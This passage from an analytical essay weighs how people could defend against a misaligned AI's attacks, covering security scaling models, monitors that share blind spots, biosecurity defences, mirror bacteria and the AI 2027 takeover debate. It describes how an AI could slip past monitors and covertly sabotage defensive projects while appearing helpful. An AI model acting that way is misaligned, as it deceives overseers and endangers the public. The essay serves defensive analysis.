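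As with the twenty dangerous technologies, the 37 per cent figure is too low if the same strength or weakness decides the outcome of every attempt. For example, if the 1 per cent is the chance that a vaccine doesn't work at all against a particular virus, the chance of surviving 100 attacks with that virus stays at about 99 per cent. An attacker that learns from each failure will do better than calculated, but the defender can learn from failed attacks too, and nobody knows which side would learn faster.

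Layering defences is another way to reach the higher standard. If two layers each stop 99 per cent of attacks and fail independently, together they stop 99.99 per cent, which gives about a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 attacks. Building a second good layer is usually easier than making the first one nearly perfect, as long as the two don't share a weakness.

### When both sides spend more

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of sites and a defender whose budget can grow to cover them. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple mathematical model of software to examine what happens as both sides invest more.

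A program contains a fixed number of flaws, and both sides search for them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds D, each at random, the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, where neither A nor D can be more than N. With 100 flaws, two sides that find ten each leave the attacker with nine. If they find 50 each, the attacker has 25. At 90 each it is back to nine, and at 100 it has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and helps the defender later, because there are few left to miss.

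Garfinkel and Dafoe show the pattern when both sides invest equally, but the same formula can describe an aligned minority whose rival searches nine times as hard.

| Flaws the defender finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws for an equal attacker | Usable flaws for an attacker making nine times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Being outnumbered is disastrous for a defender that has found only ten flaws, but once it has found 90, the attacker's ninefold advantage is worth only one extra flaw. The attacker can't find more flaws than exist, so an aligned side with a tenth of the power could in principle be quite safe if that tenth is enough to cover everything. Its safety depends on the absolute amount of defence, and the break-even formula, which treats r as fixed, is too pessimistic once coverage is nearly complete.

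The weaker side may not survive long enough to find all the flaws in its systems. If both sides grow at the same rate, the stronger one will have found 90 flaws when the weaker has found ten. Meanwhile, the stronger side can use most of the flaws in its rival's systems.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, in which a defender spreads its army along a front and the attacker concentrates at a few points. The attacker usually needs a larger force than the defender wherever it strikes, but only so many soldiers can fight effectively in one place. Once the defender has enough soldiers at every point, sending more attackers doesn't help. In Normandy in 1944, Allied deception made the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites, and the Allies still struggled, with congestion on Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest, though this can't be tested,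 that with much larger armies on both sides the Germans could have defended each site more comfortably.

They give four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where the defender's coverage is much weaker than its own.
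- The attack fails if it fails everywhere, and does significant damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its missile, and every missile that gets through hits its target. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. To prevent this increase, a ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth on both sides to keep helping the attacker. They are far from certain, but they think defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, might eventually fill the space around a target.

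The software model has problems too. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems rarely stop changing. New features, suppliers' changes and even repairs can introduce flaws, so a defender that has found 90 out of 100 flaws may soon face another 50. The defender can find them all only if it finds flaws faster than programmers create them. But if both sides search with similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this helps the defender.

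### Does the pattern hold for living targets?

Garfinkel and Dafoe mention pathogen attacks only as a subject for future work, so we have to infer whether their pattern applies to disease. The answer depends on what the defender is trying to cover.

A defender who develops vaccines for one pathogen at a time looks unlikely to cover them all, because the number of possible pathogens may have no limit. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an attacker can get round a specific countermeasure by switching to a different agent or by modifying the original one until the countermeasure stops working. Unlike a software flaw, which developers can fix for good, a possible pathogen can't be removed from nature or from the range of things a laboratory might make.

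The defender could instead cover the ways a pathogen can enter the body, which are few. Infections reach people through the air, food, water, broken skin, insects and contact with others. A barrier that keeps particles out of the lungs doesn't need to recognise what they are, so changing the pathogen's genes may not help the attacker much. The essay's conclusions favour broad countermeasures over narrow ones for much the same reason, and a comment on it recommends protective equipment, air filters and shelters. So the first two conditions are at least plausible, although the defender has to cover these routes for each of eight billion people.

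The third condition is easy to meet, since most people today have no such protection. Contagion complicates the fourth. One infection can lead to millions, which makes gaps more dangerous than in the software model, but contagion also means that coverage needn't be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, blocking just over two thirds of those infections makes the outbreak shrink. The benefit of extra protection can therefore arrive quite suddenly, before everyone has it. This doesn't help against an agent that doesn't spread between people, or against an attacker that infects millions directly.

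Timing is the weakest part of the comparison. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, both sides finish investing before they fight a single round. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises a 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, says that four of the report's five broad asymmetries between attack and defence favour the attacker. One of the four is speed, because pathogens multiply exponentially after release, while people have to discover, test, approve and manufacture a vaccine. Spending that would provide complete coverage in two years therefore gives little protection against a disease that arrives this month.

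The pattern therefore seems more likely to apply to barriers installed in advance than to treatments developed for a particular disease. How much those barriers cost and how well they work would have to be measured.

### The attacker's dilemma

Most serious attacks consist of many steps, each of which may leave evidence, whereas in the defender's dilemma an attack is a single event that succeeds or fails. The attacker has to stay hidden through the whole operation because the defender needs to notice only once. Computer security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma.

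Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, with a 10 per cent chance that someone notices each one. The chance that every step goes unnoticed is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, so a monitor that misses nine steps out of ten would still expose about 96 per cent of attacks. Large operations also tend to involve more steps, more equipment and more people who might talk, so the most dangerous plans could be the hardest to hide.

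The result is sensitive to both the chance of detection at each step and the number of steps. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, more than half of attacks stay hidden. If the attacker finds a plan with only ten steps, it stays hidden about 35 per cent of the time even when the chance is 10 per cent. AI systems might shorten attacks by doing work that would otherwise require recruiting people or buying services.

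The defender also has to detect the attack early enough to stop it. If the last ten of the 30 steps come after the attacker has released a pathogen, the defender can prevent the release only by detecting one of the first 20, and the attacker gets through those unnoticed about 12 per cent of the time. Even when detection comes in time, somebody must act on the warning, whether or not fear of punishment would have discouraged the attacker.

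The defender's dilemma returns when attacks are repeated. If 100 separate attackers each try the 30-step plan, and discovering one doesn't help expose the others, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one stays hidden. The defender does much better if one discovery reveals a method all the attackers use or leads to the system behind them. Cooperation makes hostile systems stronger, but it also gives the defender more ways to uncover the whole group.

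### Monitors with the same blind spot

The figure of 4 per cent also assumes that the monitor's failures are independent from one step to the next. Suppose the monitor can't detect half of all attack methods, and has a 20 per cent chance per step of detecting the other half. The average chance of detection is still 10 per cent per step, but about half of all attacks now go undetected to the end. An attacker that knows which methods the monitor misses can use them every time and never be detected.

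Adding more monitors doesn't solve this if they are copies of one another. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, study the problem mathematically for a large group of AI agents in finance. The agents are all built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that developers adapt to many tasks. Banks can normally reduce risk by spreading it over many borrowers who are unlikely to fail together. But a flaw in a shared model affects all the agents at once, so some risk remains however many agents there are. Monitors that have a common weakness likewise miss some failures however many are added.

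The risk is worse with a deliberate attacker. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if the cost of finding a flaw stays the same while the prize grows with the number of agents, a larger group is a more attractive target. Sharing one defence across 10,000 sites also makes them a more attractive target. It saves the defender $9.4 billion compared with guarding each site separately, but an attacker that finds a way through may be able to enter all 10,000.

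Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention when the harm is irreversible, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. The first conclusion follows from the assumption that review can't intercept an irreversible action once an agent takes it. This assumption is reasonable for some actions and too strong for others. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. It gives a reason to expect a limit on what monitors can do, but doesn't estimate where that limit lies.

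The obvious response is to use different models, which is expensive but not ruinous. Developing and installing three separate defences in the 10,000-site example would cost $1.8 billion, or 180 to 1, which is still much better than 1,000 to 1. The models would need to have different weaknesses, but models trained on similar data may share them even if they come from rival companies. An aligned minority may also not have three models it can trust, and a model borrowed from outside could turn out to be working for the other side.

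## Can people be protected against engineered disease?

Disease is the standard example in arguments about how an AI system might kill people on a large scale. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so an attacker would only have to release it once. It would also leave power stations, factories and data centres intact, whereas bombs that killed as many people would destroy much of what a misaligned system might have reason to keep.

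Contagion undermines Barak's argument that very large attacks take disproportionately more effort than small ones. Releasing a disease may take the same effort whether it dies out after a thousand infections or reaches a billion people. His argument still holds for killing the last survivors, because the disease may never reach them.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that pandemics are almost useless to powerful states as weapons, because they spread slowly and nobody can aim them. Neither drawback would matter much to a misaligned AI whose goal was to kill or disable everyone. Esvelt was writing about human attackers, mainly terrorists, but most of the defences he proposes don't depend on who the attacker is. The table gives his 2022 estimates for the defences, which may have changed since, particularly the prices of sequencing and lamps.

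| Defence | Cost | Expected effect | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Free to the companies that make DNA | Over 100 times less unauthorised access to dangerous DNA | Two years to cover every DNA-making machine, once a free system exists |
| Sequencing wastewater | Under $1 billion a year for all 328 US ports of entry | Detects anything that spreads exponentially | No estimate |
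| Respirators for essential workers | Under $300 per person | Exposure in a small room falls from 10,000 infectious units to between 1 and 6 | Days, from an existing stockpile |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Removes over 90% of pathogens, in seconds if the lamps are bright enough | Safety research has to come first |
| New vaccines | No estimate | Varies, and may be nothing | 100 days, as an official goal |

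### Screening DNA orders

Genetic engineers usually order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the company compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that making the DNA turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule, so this step is a natural place to stop an attack.

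In 2022, companies that voluntarily screened their DNA orders supplied about 80 per cent of the world market. Esvelt thought others avoided screening because the software raised many false alarms, which experts had to check by hand. He helped found SecureDNA, which offers free automatic screening, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it would work. He estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had the skills to build a virus by following published instructions. If all of them had to buy their DNA, reducing access a hundredfold would leave about 300 who could build one.

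This would be a large gain against lone attackers, but Esvelt accepts that screening can't stop well-resourced ones, who don't rely on commercial suppliers. A powerful AI system with its own laboratory would be in that group. AI may also weaken screening. Chan and colleagues explain that conventional systems mostly look for similarity to known hazards, and AI tools can design working sequences that don't resemble any of them.

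Screening could still help against a strong attacker by forcing it to acquire equipment it would not otherwise need, because somebody might notice the extra purchases.

### Finding an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients fall ill, which may be too late if it spreads for weeks before causing symptoms. Esvelt proposes looking for it in sewage. Laboratories would take daily samples from airports and arriving aircraft and read all the genetic material in them, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Most of it would be harmless and fairly constant in amount, so a sequence that kept doubling would stand out, even if nobody had seen it before.

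Esvelt argues that no pandemic could escape such a system, because every pathogen has to copy its genetic material to spread. A basic version covering major air hubs worldwide might cost as little as tens of millions of dollars a year. Once laboratories have identified a pathogen, they can switch to cheaper and more sensitive tests to map how far it has spread.

Early warning matters because infections can multiply quickly. If they double every three days, a warning two weeks earlier comes when about 25 times fewer people are infected. Starting from a single case, the disease would reach eight billion people after 33 doublings, or about 99 days. A real outbreak would take longer, because growth slows as people stay at home or become immune, but this gives an idea of how long defenders have.

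A deliberate attack could leave people less time. If it infected 10,000 people in many cities on the first day, only about 20 doublings would remain, or 59 days. Some of those days would pass before anyone knew, because the disease has to become fairly common before it shows up in sewage. Detection is therefore worth little unless people have a response ready.

### Respirators

Esvelt proposes protecting the people who keep everyone else alive. If food, water, power, policing and healthcare continue, the rest of the population can stay at home without starving. He counts just over 10 per cent of Americans as essential in this sense, though his budget allows for a seventh of the population.

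These workers would wear respirators with a battery-powered pump that blows filtered air into a mask. Existing models are uncomfortable and easy to misuse. Esvelt wanted one that an untrained person could wear all day. As of 2022, nobody had developed an affordable version, although he thought it probably required no fundamental advance.

The figure of 10,000 infectious units in the table is Esvelt's rough estimate for someone who shares a small room with a measles patient. A respirator in perfect condition would remove more than 99.9 per cent of them, but even one unit might be enough to infect the wearer. Esvelt suggests adding small germicidal lamps to the respirator to kill what the filter misses. The wearer can also become infected by touching the outside of the respirator while taking it off.

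Equipping a seventh of the world's population, about 1.1 billion people, at $300 each would cost roughly $340 billion, less than the world spends on its armed forces in a year. Equipping all eight billion would cost $2.4 trillion. The smaller plan would prevent the collapse of society, but it would prevent mass death only if everyone else could isolate themselves, perhaps for months. That would be hard for the many people who live in crowded homes or store only a few days' food.

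Protecting people from engineered disease could become easier as robots improve. If robots deliver food and repair power lines, people rely less on each other's work, and fewer of them have to leave home during an outbreak. The same robots could also make a misaligned AI less dependent on human workers.

### Cleaning the air

Respirators protect only those who wear them, and people won't wear them against a disease they don't know about or don't take seriously. Cleaner indoor air protects everyone in the building all the time.

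Ventilation is the oldest method. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 than people in other indoor spaces. But Esvelt notes that bringing ordinary buildings up to this standard is expensive and often noisy. Conventional ultraviolet lamps kill pathogens more cheaply, but they can damage skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads, which works best in rooms with high ceilings.

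Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Viruses and bacteria have no such covering and are small enough for the light to pass through. Lamps could therefore shine directly into a room full of people.

How well this works depends on how bright the lamps are allowed to be. Esvelt compares two official limits on exposure. Under the stricter one, lamps would remove about 80 per cent of airborne pathogens in five minutes, and under the looser one, more than 99 per cent. This would greatly reduce infection across an office. But he assumes droplets take only a second to pass between two people in conversation, and in that time lamps at even the looser limit would remove only about 5 per cent. He suggests much brighter lamps that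 switch on when someone speaks, coughs or sneezes, if research shows that they are safe.

The remaining uncertainty is about far-UVC's effects on people. In 2022 nobody had tested whether it reduces infections in a human population. According to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity then spent two years on a research plan. The plan starts with studies of the doses that real rooms need and the light's biological and chemical effects, and ends with randomised trials in real settings. In *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, the charity adviser Founders Pledge estimates that germicidal lamps of all kinds can reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75 per cent. It considers far-UVC probably safe but still more expensive than conventional ultraviolet, and says it needs more study, partly because the light can produce ozone.

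Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. That looks optimistic at the prices he gives. If ten workers share 100 square metres, infections cost $20,000 a year and the lamps cost between $10,000 and $20,000. The lamps would therefore have to prevent at least half of all illness to pay for themselves. LED lamps might change this, but in 2022 their efficiency had to improve at least fiftyfold to be competitive.

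### Vaccines and treatments

Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genetic sequence, so faster design would save little time. But testing, approval, manufacture and distribution take months. The G7 countries aim to have a vaccine ready 100 days after sequencing. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of its sequencing in South Africa in November 2021.

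Some diseases, such as HIV, may never have a vaccine. Governments can stockpile medicines that work against whole families of viruses, which would be available on the first day of an outbreak. But an attacker who knows what is in the stockpile can choose a pathogen that it doesn't treat. Esvelt supports investment in both vaccines and medicines but regards neither as a reliable defence. He criticises an American pandemic plan that assigned more than two thirds of its budget to biomedicine.

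Even so, barriers can make a late vaccine more useful. Suppose cleaner air and respirators slow the outbreak that began with a single case, so that infections double every six days instead of every three. There would be about 100,000 cases on day 100, rather than billions, and the vaccine could still protect almost everyone. AI could also make a vaccine available sooner by speeding up trials and manufacture, though safety trials are difficult to shorten when some side effects take months to appear.

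### How much has AI helped attackers?

Esvelt's estimates concern the cost of defence. Evidence about attackers comes mostly from tests of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best of these, a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

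Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined all the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

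The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped because so few people succeeded. Forecasters had expected success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

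AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who used AI answered more than 17 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had only the internet. Chan and colleagues also see AI helping mainly with digital tasks in the wider literature, while manual skill remains a substantial barrier.

AI companies have been cautious about relying on that barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of them added safeguards to new models in 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability, the level at which its rules require stronger protection. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than its earlier models, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning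 for chemical and biological risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that they had no definitive proof of danger, but they couldn't rule out that their models would seriously help novices. More capable models have since replaced all of these.

### What trials with novices leave out

None of this evidence measures what a capable AI could do as the attacker. Hong and colleagues measured how much a chatbot helps a beginner, and much of the beginners' difficulty came from inexperience. They often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, or didn't know what to ask next. A misaligned AI wouldn't need to explain anything to a beginner. It might work through skilled people or automated laboratories, and might have years rather than eight weeks.

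Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and note that automated laboratory equipment could change them. But the trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

Chan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure AI's effect separately for each kind of attacker. Lone individuals mainly gain information, which they may be unable to use. Organised groups can combine it with skills and equipment they already have. States gain less in relative terms because they start with so much, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands. An AI system with its own industry would be more like a state than a lone individual. Chan and colleagues also say that no published study has yet shown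 AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation that it works, although the barriers are shrinking.

Physical work slows defenders too, and at a worse time, because an attacker can finish its laboratory work before the release, possibly with no deadline. So if AI speeds up thinking much more than physical work, it could help the attacker more, unless the defenders have done their physical work in advance.

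### Does the attacker have the advantage?

Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The study is the RAND report on the asymmetries between attack and defence, so the citation shouldn't count as a second, independent finding. The judgement is also about the present, when almost no buildings have germicidal lamps and almost no workers have good respirators.

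Better evidence is scarce for several reasons. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons development could break national laws or international treaties, and that publishing it could help attackers. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks. Governments also keep much of what they know secret. There is little evidence on how well measures to make society more resilient would work against threats from AI. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r, the amount of defence needed per unit of attack, for engineered disease.

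The balance can also change while people are trying to measure it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) deals with AI models that anyone, attacker or defender, can download and use. It argues that releasing them can strengthen a society's defences, but reduces the overall risk only if those defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers. By that standard, knowing how to build a good air filter does little to protect people until the filters are installed.

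### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world, and people become an obstacle to its expansion. In mid-2030 it releases about a dozen engineered diseases, which spread unnoticed to almost everyone. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

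In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this ending gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. The same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with medicine that good would also have much better protection against disease.

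Buterin thinks that three improvements together could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. Cleaner air would cut it by a factor of 4, and tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, would cut it by a factor of 3. Simple ways of strengthening the immune system in the airways would add a factor of 1.5, for a total of 18. He says that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

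These are guesses, and the first is optimistic, because a fourfold reduction is 75 per cent, the top of Founders Pledge's range for germicidal lamps. At the bottom of that range, 30 per cent, the three improvements together would reduce the spread only about sixfold. That would still end an outbreak in which each infected person would otherwise infect three others, but not one of measles, in which one case can infect 12 to 18 people who have no immunity. The second guess depends on people testing positive before they infect others, and Esvelt expects even the best testing and contact tracing to fail against diseases that people pass on within two or three days.

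Buterin's argument about detection is stronger. The attack in *AI 2027* works only if nobody notices the diseases before they kill, and widespread sequencing would make them very hard to miss. He also argues that slow governments need not be an obstacle, because if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. His more speculative ideas include a wearable device that makes and injects medicines as soon as an infection begins.

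He writes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and that his disease defences don't cover tiny killer drones or mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. But he claims that an attack would probably fail at least in part, and that the risk of failure could deter an AI that is already powerful and has much to lose. Deterrence would also depend on what the AI wants. An AI that wants land and energy might hold back at the prospect of a long war, but one that aims to kill people would count a half-successful attack as progress. Esvelt argues that attackers who simply want mass death can be deterred only by convincing them that every possible attack will fail.

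In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) says that history is usually messy, and that he can imagine something more like a messy war than a single clean strike. The AI 2027 scenario was kept simple partly for brevity. He also agrees that a rival AI on the human side, working with a technology company, could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, including a biological one. But he expects humans to lose if the first superintelligence is misaligned and has won the trust of its developer and the US government.

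His main reason is that there may be no such rival. The misaligned systems might have used their early advantage to merge with competitors or drive them out of business. Only the misaligned systems could then develop Buterin's wearable device, and they would sabotage it. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, makes a similar point in a comment under Kokotajlo's post. If the best AIs all belong to one coalition, the defensive technology has to come from them, and they can fail to produce it or produce poor versions. He adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of, so blocking one imagined plan is little evidence that people would be safe.

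Tom Davidson, another researcher, asks whether the AIs could do this without being caught. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had missed, that would be a warning. Kokotajlo replies that the AIs could openly fund many impressive projects except the ones that would stop them. Some employees would become suspicious, but they would struggle to convince the others, because there could be many innocent reasons for leaving out a project.

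Davidson's test seems more promising for disease than Kokotajlo allows, because people already have a list of defences, most of which Esvelt published in 2022. If an AI that claimed to be protecting humanity kept finding reasons to put off air filters, respirators and sequencing, outsiders would know what was missing. The test would be much weaker for defences that only a superintelligence could invent. It also assumes that people act on what they know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, observes in the same discussion that even COVID-19 didn't lead to massive investment in defences before the next disaster.

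If aligned systems exist alongside the misaligned ones, much of Kokotajlo's objection no longer applies, and he says he would then agree with Buterin about the wearable device. Even an aligned minority might protect people from engineered disease fairly well, because lamps and filters keep working once installed, however many resources the other side has. Installing them also takes far less industry than covering the prairies with factories.

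The minority would still have to persuade people to accept its help, and people may not know which AI systems are on their side. This matters most for the most advanced defences. A device that can inject anything into anyone at any moment would be an ideal weapon if a misaligned system had designed it or could hack it. Filters and respirators do less, but an engineer can test them without trusting whoever built them, by measuring how many particles get through.

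## Can food, air and the living world be protected?

Lamps and filters can protect people from disease because people spend most of their time indoors, but wheat fields, forests and oceans are in the open. At the prices Esvelt gave in 2022, hanging far-ultraviolet lamps over all the world's cropland, which covers only about a tenth of the land, would cost at least $1.5 quadrillion a year, more than ten times the world's economic output.

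Most other disease defences don't work outdoors either. Masks and staying at home can't protect a wheat field. Farmers can vaccinate cattle, and breeders can make a crop resistant to a particular disease, but nobody can treat every wild insect, tree and soil microbe, and farming depends on many of them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, defence wins in the end only if the defender can cover every point, which looks impossible in the open biosphere.

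Machines can do without nearly all of the living world, so a misaligned AI could ruin it without harming itself. How well a defender could respond depends on the source of the damage, which might be a new organism, a swarm of machines, a nuclear war or ordinary industry.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed building blocks in its DNA and left-handed ones in its proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but in December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should make one (*Confronting risks of mirror life*). The 38 signatories, Esvelt among them, included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

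They argue that living things recognise each other largely by the shape of their molecules. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and a receptor that fits a molecule may not fit its mirror image, just as a right-hand glove doesn't fit a left hand. The body also has to cut a bacterium's proteins into pieces to mount a full immune response, and mirror proteins resist cutting in experiments. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying, in people, other animals and plants.

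Cooper and Sweere (2026) explain in *Microbial Primer* that mirror bacteria could harm a host through their numbers alone, without producing toxins. They compare the likely effect to two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system. Both disorders kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

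Most bacteria in soil and water die because something attacks them. The most common killers are phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and a phage could not reproduce inside a mirror cell. Microbes that graze on bacteria would struggle to digest mirror cells. If hardly anything killed them, mirror bacteria could spread even while growing slowly. Food would be the main limit on their growth, since most sugars in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many places have enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow.

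The experiments tested mirror molecules, so conclusions about a whole mirror organism are inferences. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the mammalian immune system is "not completely defenseless", because a vaccine built from right-handed amino acids has produced antibodies. Cooper and Sweere accept that some defences would still work and that a mirror bacterium would lack the tools ordinary pathogens use to attach to tissue and invade it, but they still expect immune defences to fail broadly. Their view is not independent support for the 2024 warning, since Cooper signed it and Sweere works for a fund concerned with mirror biology.

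Adamala and colleagues considered several countermeasures against mirror bacteria, including mirror-image antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror phages. They concluded that these might protect some people and places but were very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

Patients look easier to protect than the environment. Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, to work against mirror bacteria, although antibiotics usually rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria. Other drugs may work less well. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports simulations in which antibiotics bound less strongly to mirror versions of their targets.

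Cooper and Sweere call control of mirror bacteria in the environment "close to hopeless". Even an engineered predator would probably not eradicate them, because a predator that eats only mirror bacteria starves as they become rare, and the survivors can then recover. It might clear a pond, but animals, travellers and ocean currents could bring the bacteria back. After a release, therefore, no amount of spending by the defender would restore the biosphere, whatever the attack had cost.

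The remaining option is to prevent anyone from creating mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues recommend banning research that aims to create them and considering a system to monitor purchases of the key ingredients, so that anyone who tries faces many slow, expensive steps. Two of the signatories, writing for Think Global Health, say that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a strategy RAND published in July 2026 calls on the United States to work with China and other scientific powers on prevention, because defence may become impossible as soon as the first organism exists. Interest in the benefits continues, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a meeting of the Biophysical Society of Japan where speakers discussed new drugs and materials alongside the risks.

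RAND wants a world in which every actor able to create mirror life "chooses not to". This is a reasonable aim among humans, because mirror life would put all of them at risk. A misaligned AI would not share that risk, and it might be able to create mirror life in much less than ten years if AI speeds up biology. Aligned systems could watch for the necessary materials and equipment, but as with DNA screening, this would work least well against a rival with its own laboratories and suppliers.

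### Machines that copy themselves

An older worry is microscopic machines that build copies of themselves out of living matter. They don't exist either, and some scientists doubt that they are possible. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast they could consume the biosphere.

Several things would slow these machines down, including their travel speed, their energy needs and the supply of chemical elements. Freitas focused on waste heat. He assumed that the machines would use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of material, all of which would end up as heat. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume everything. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to notice.

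A rough calculation shows why heat matters. All living things together have a dry weight of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting them at 100 megajoules per kilogram would release about 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or a hundred times humanity's present energy use. If the machines did this in a week, they would give off heat faster than the Earth absorbs it from the sun.

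Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would catch every case he examined early enough for a response. But heat is a poor warning at the beginning. A tonne of machines would have to double 40 times to equal the weight of all living things. After 20 doublings, they would weigh only a millionth of that, and the planet as a whole would be no warmer. The defender would need sensors close to wherever the machines started, including in forests and on the seabed, as well as thermometers that track the global average.

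The defender would also need a way to stop dangerous replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports Freitas's view that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The best-known proposal is the "active shield", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986. It is a network of devices, spread through the environment in advance, that would detect and destroy the replicators.

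Bill Joy, a computer scientist and critic of nanotechnology, objected that the shield would be dangerous because a fault could make it attack the life it was supposed to protect. Mirror phages have the same problem. A defence that covers the whole biosphere almost has to spread by itself, and its owners may then be unable to recall it.

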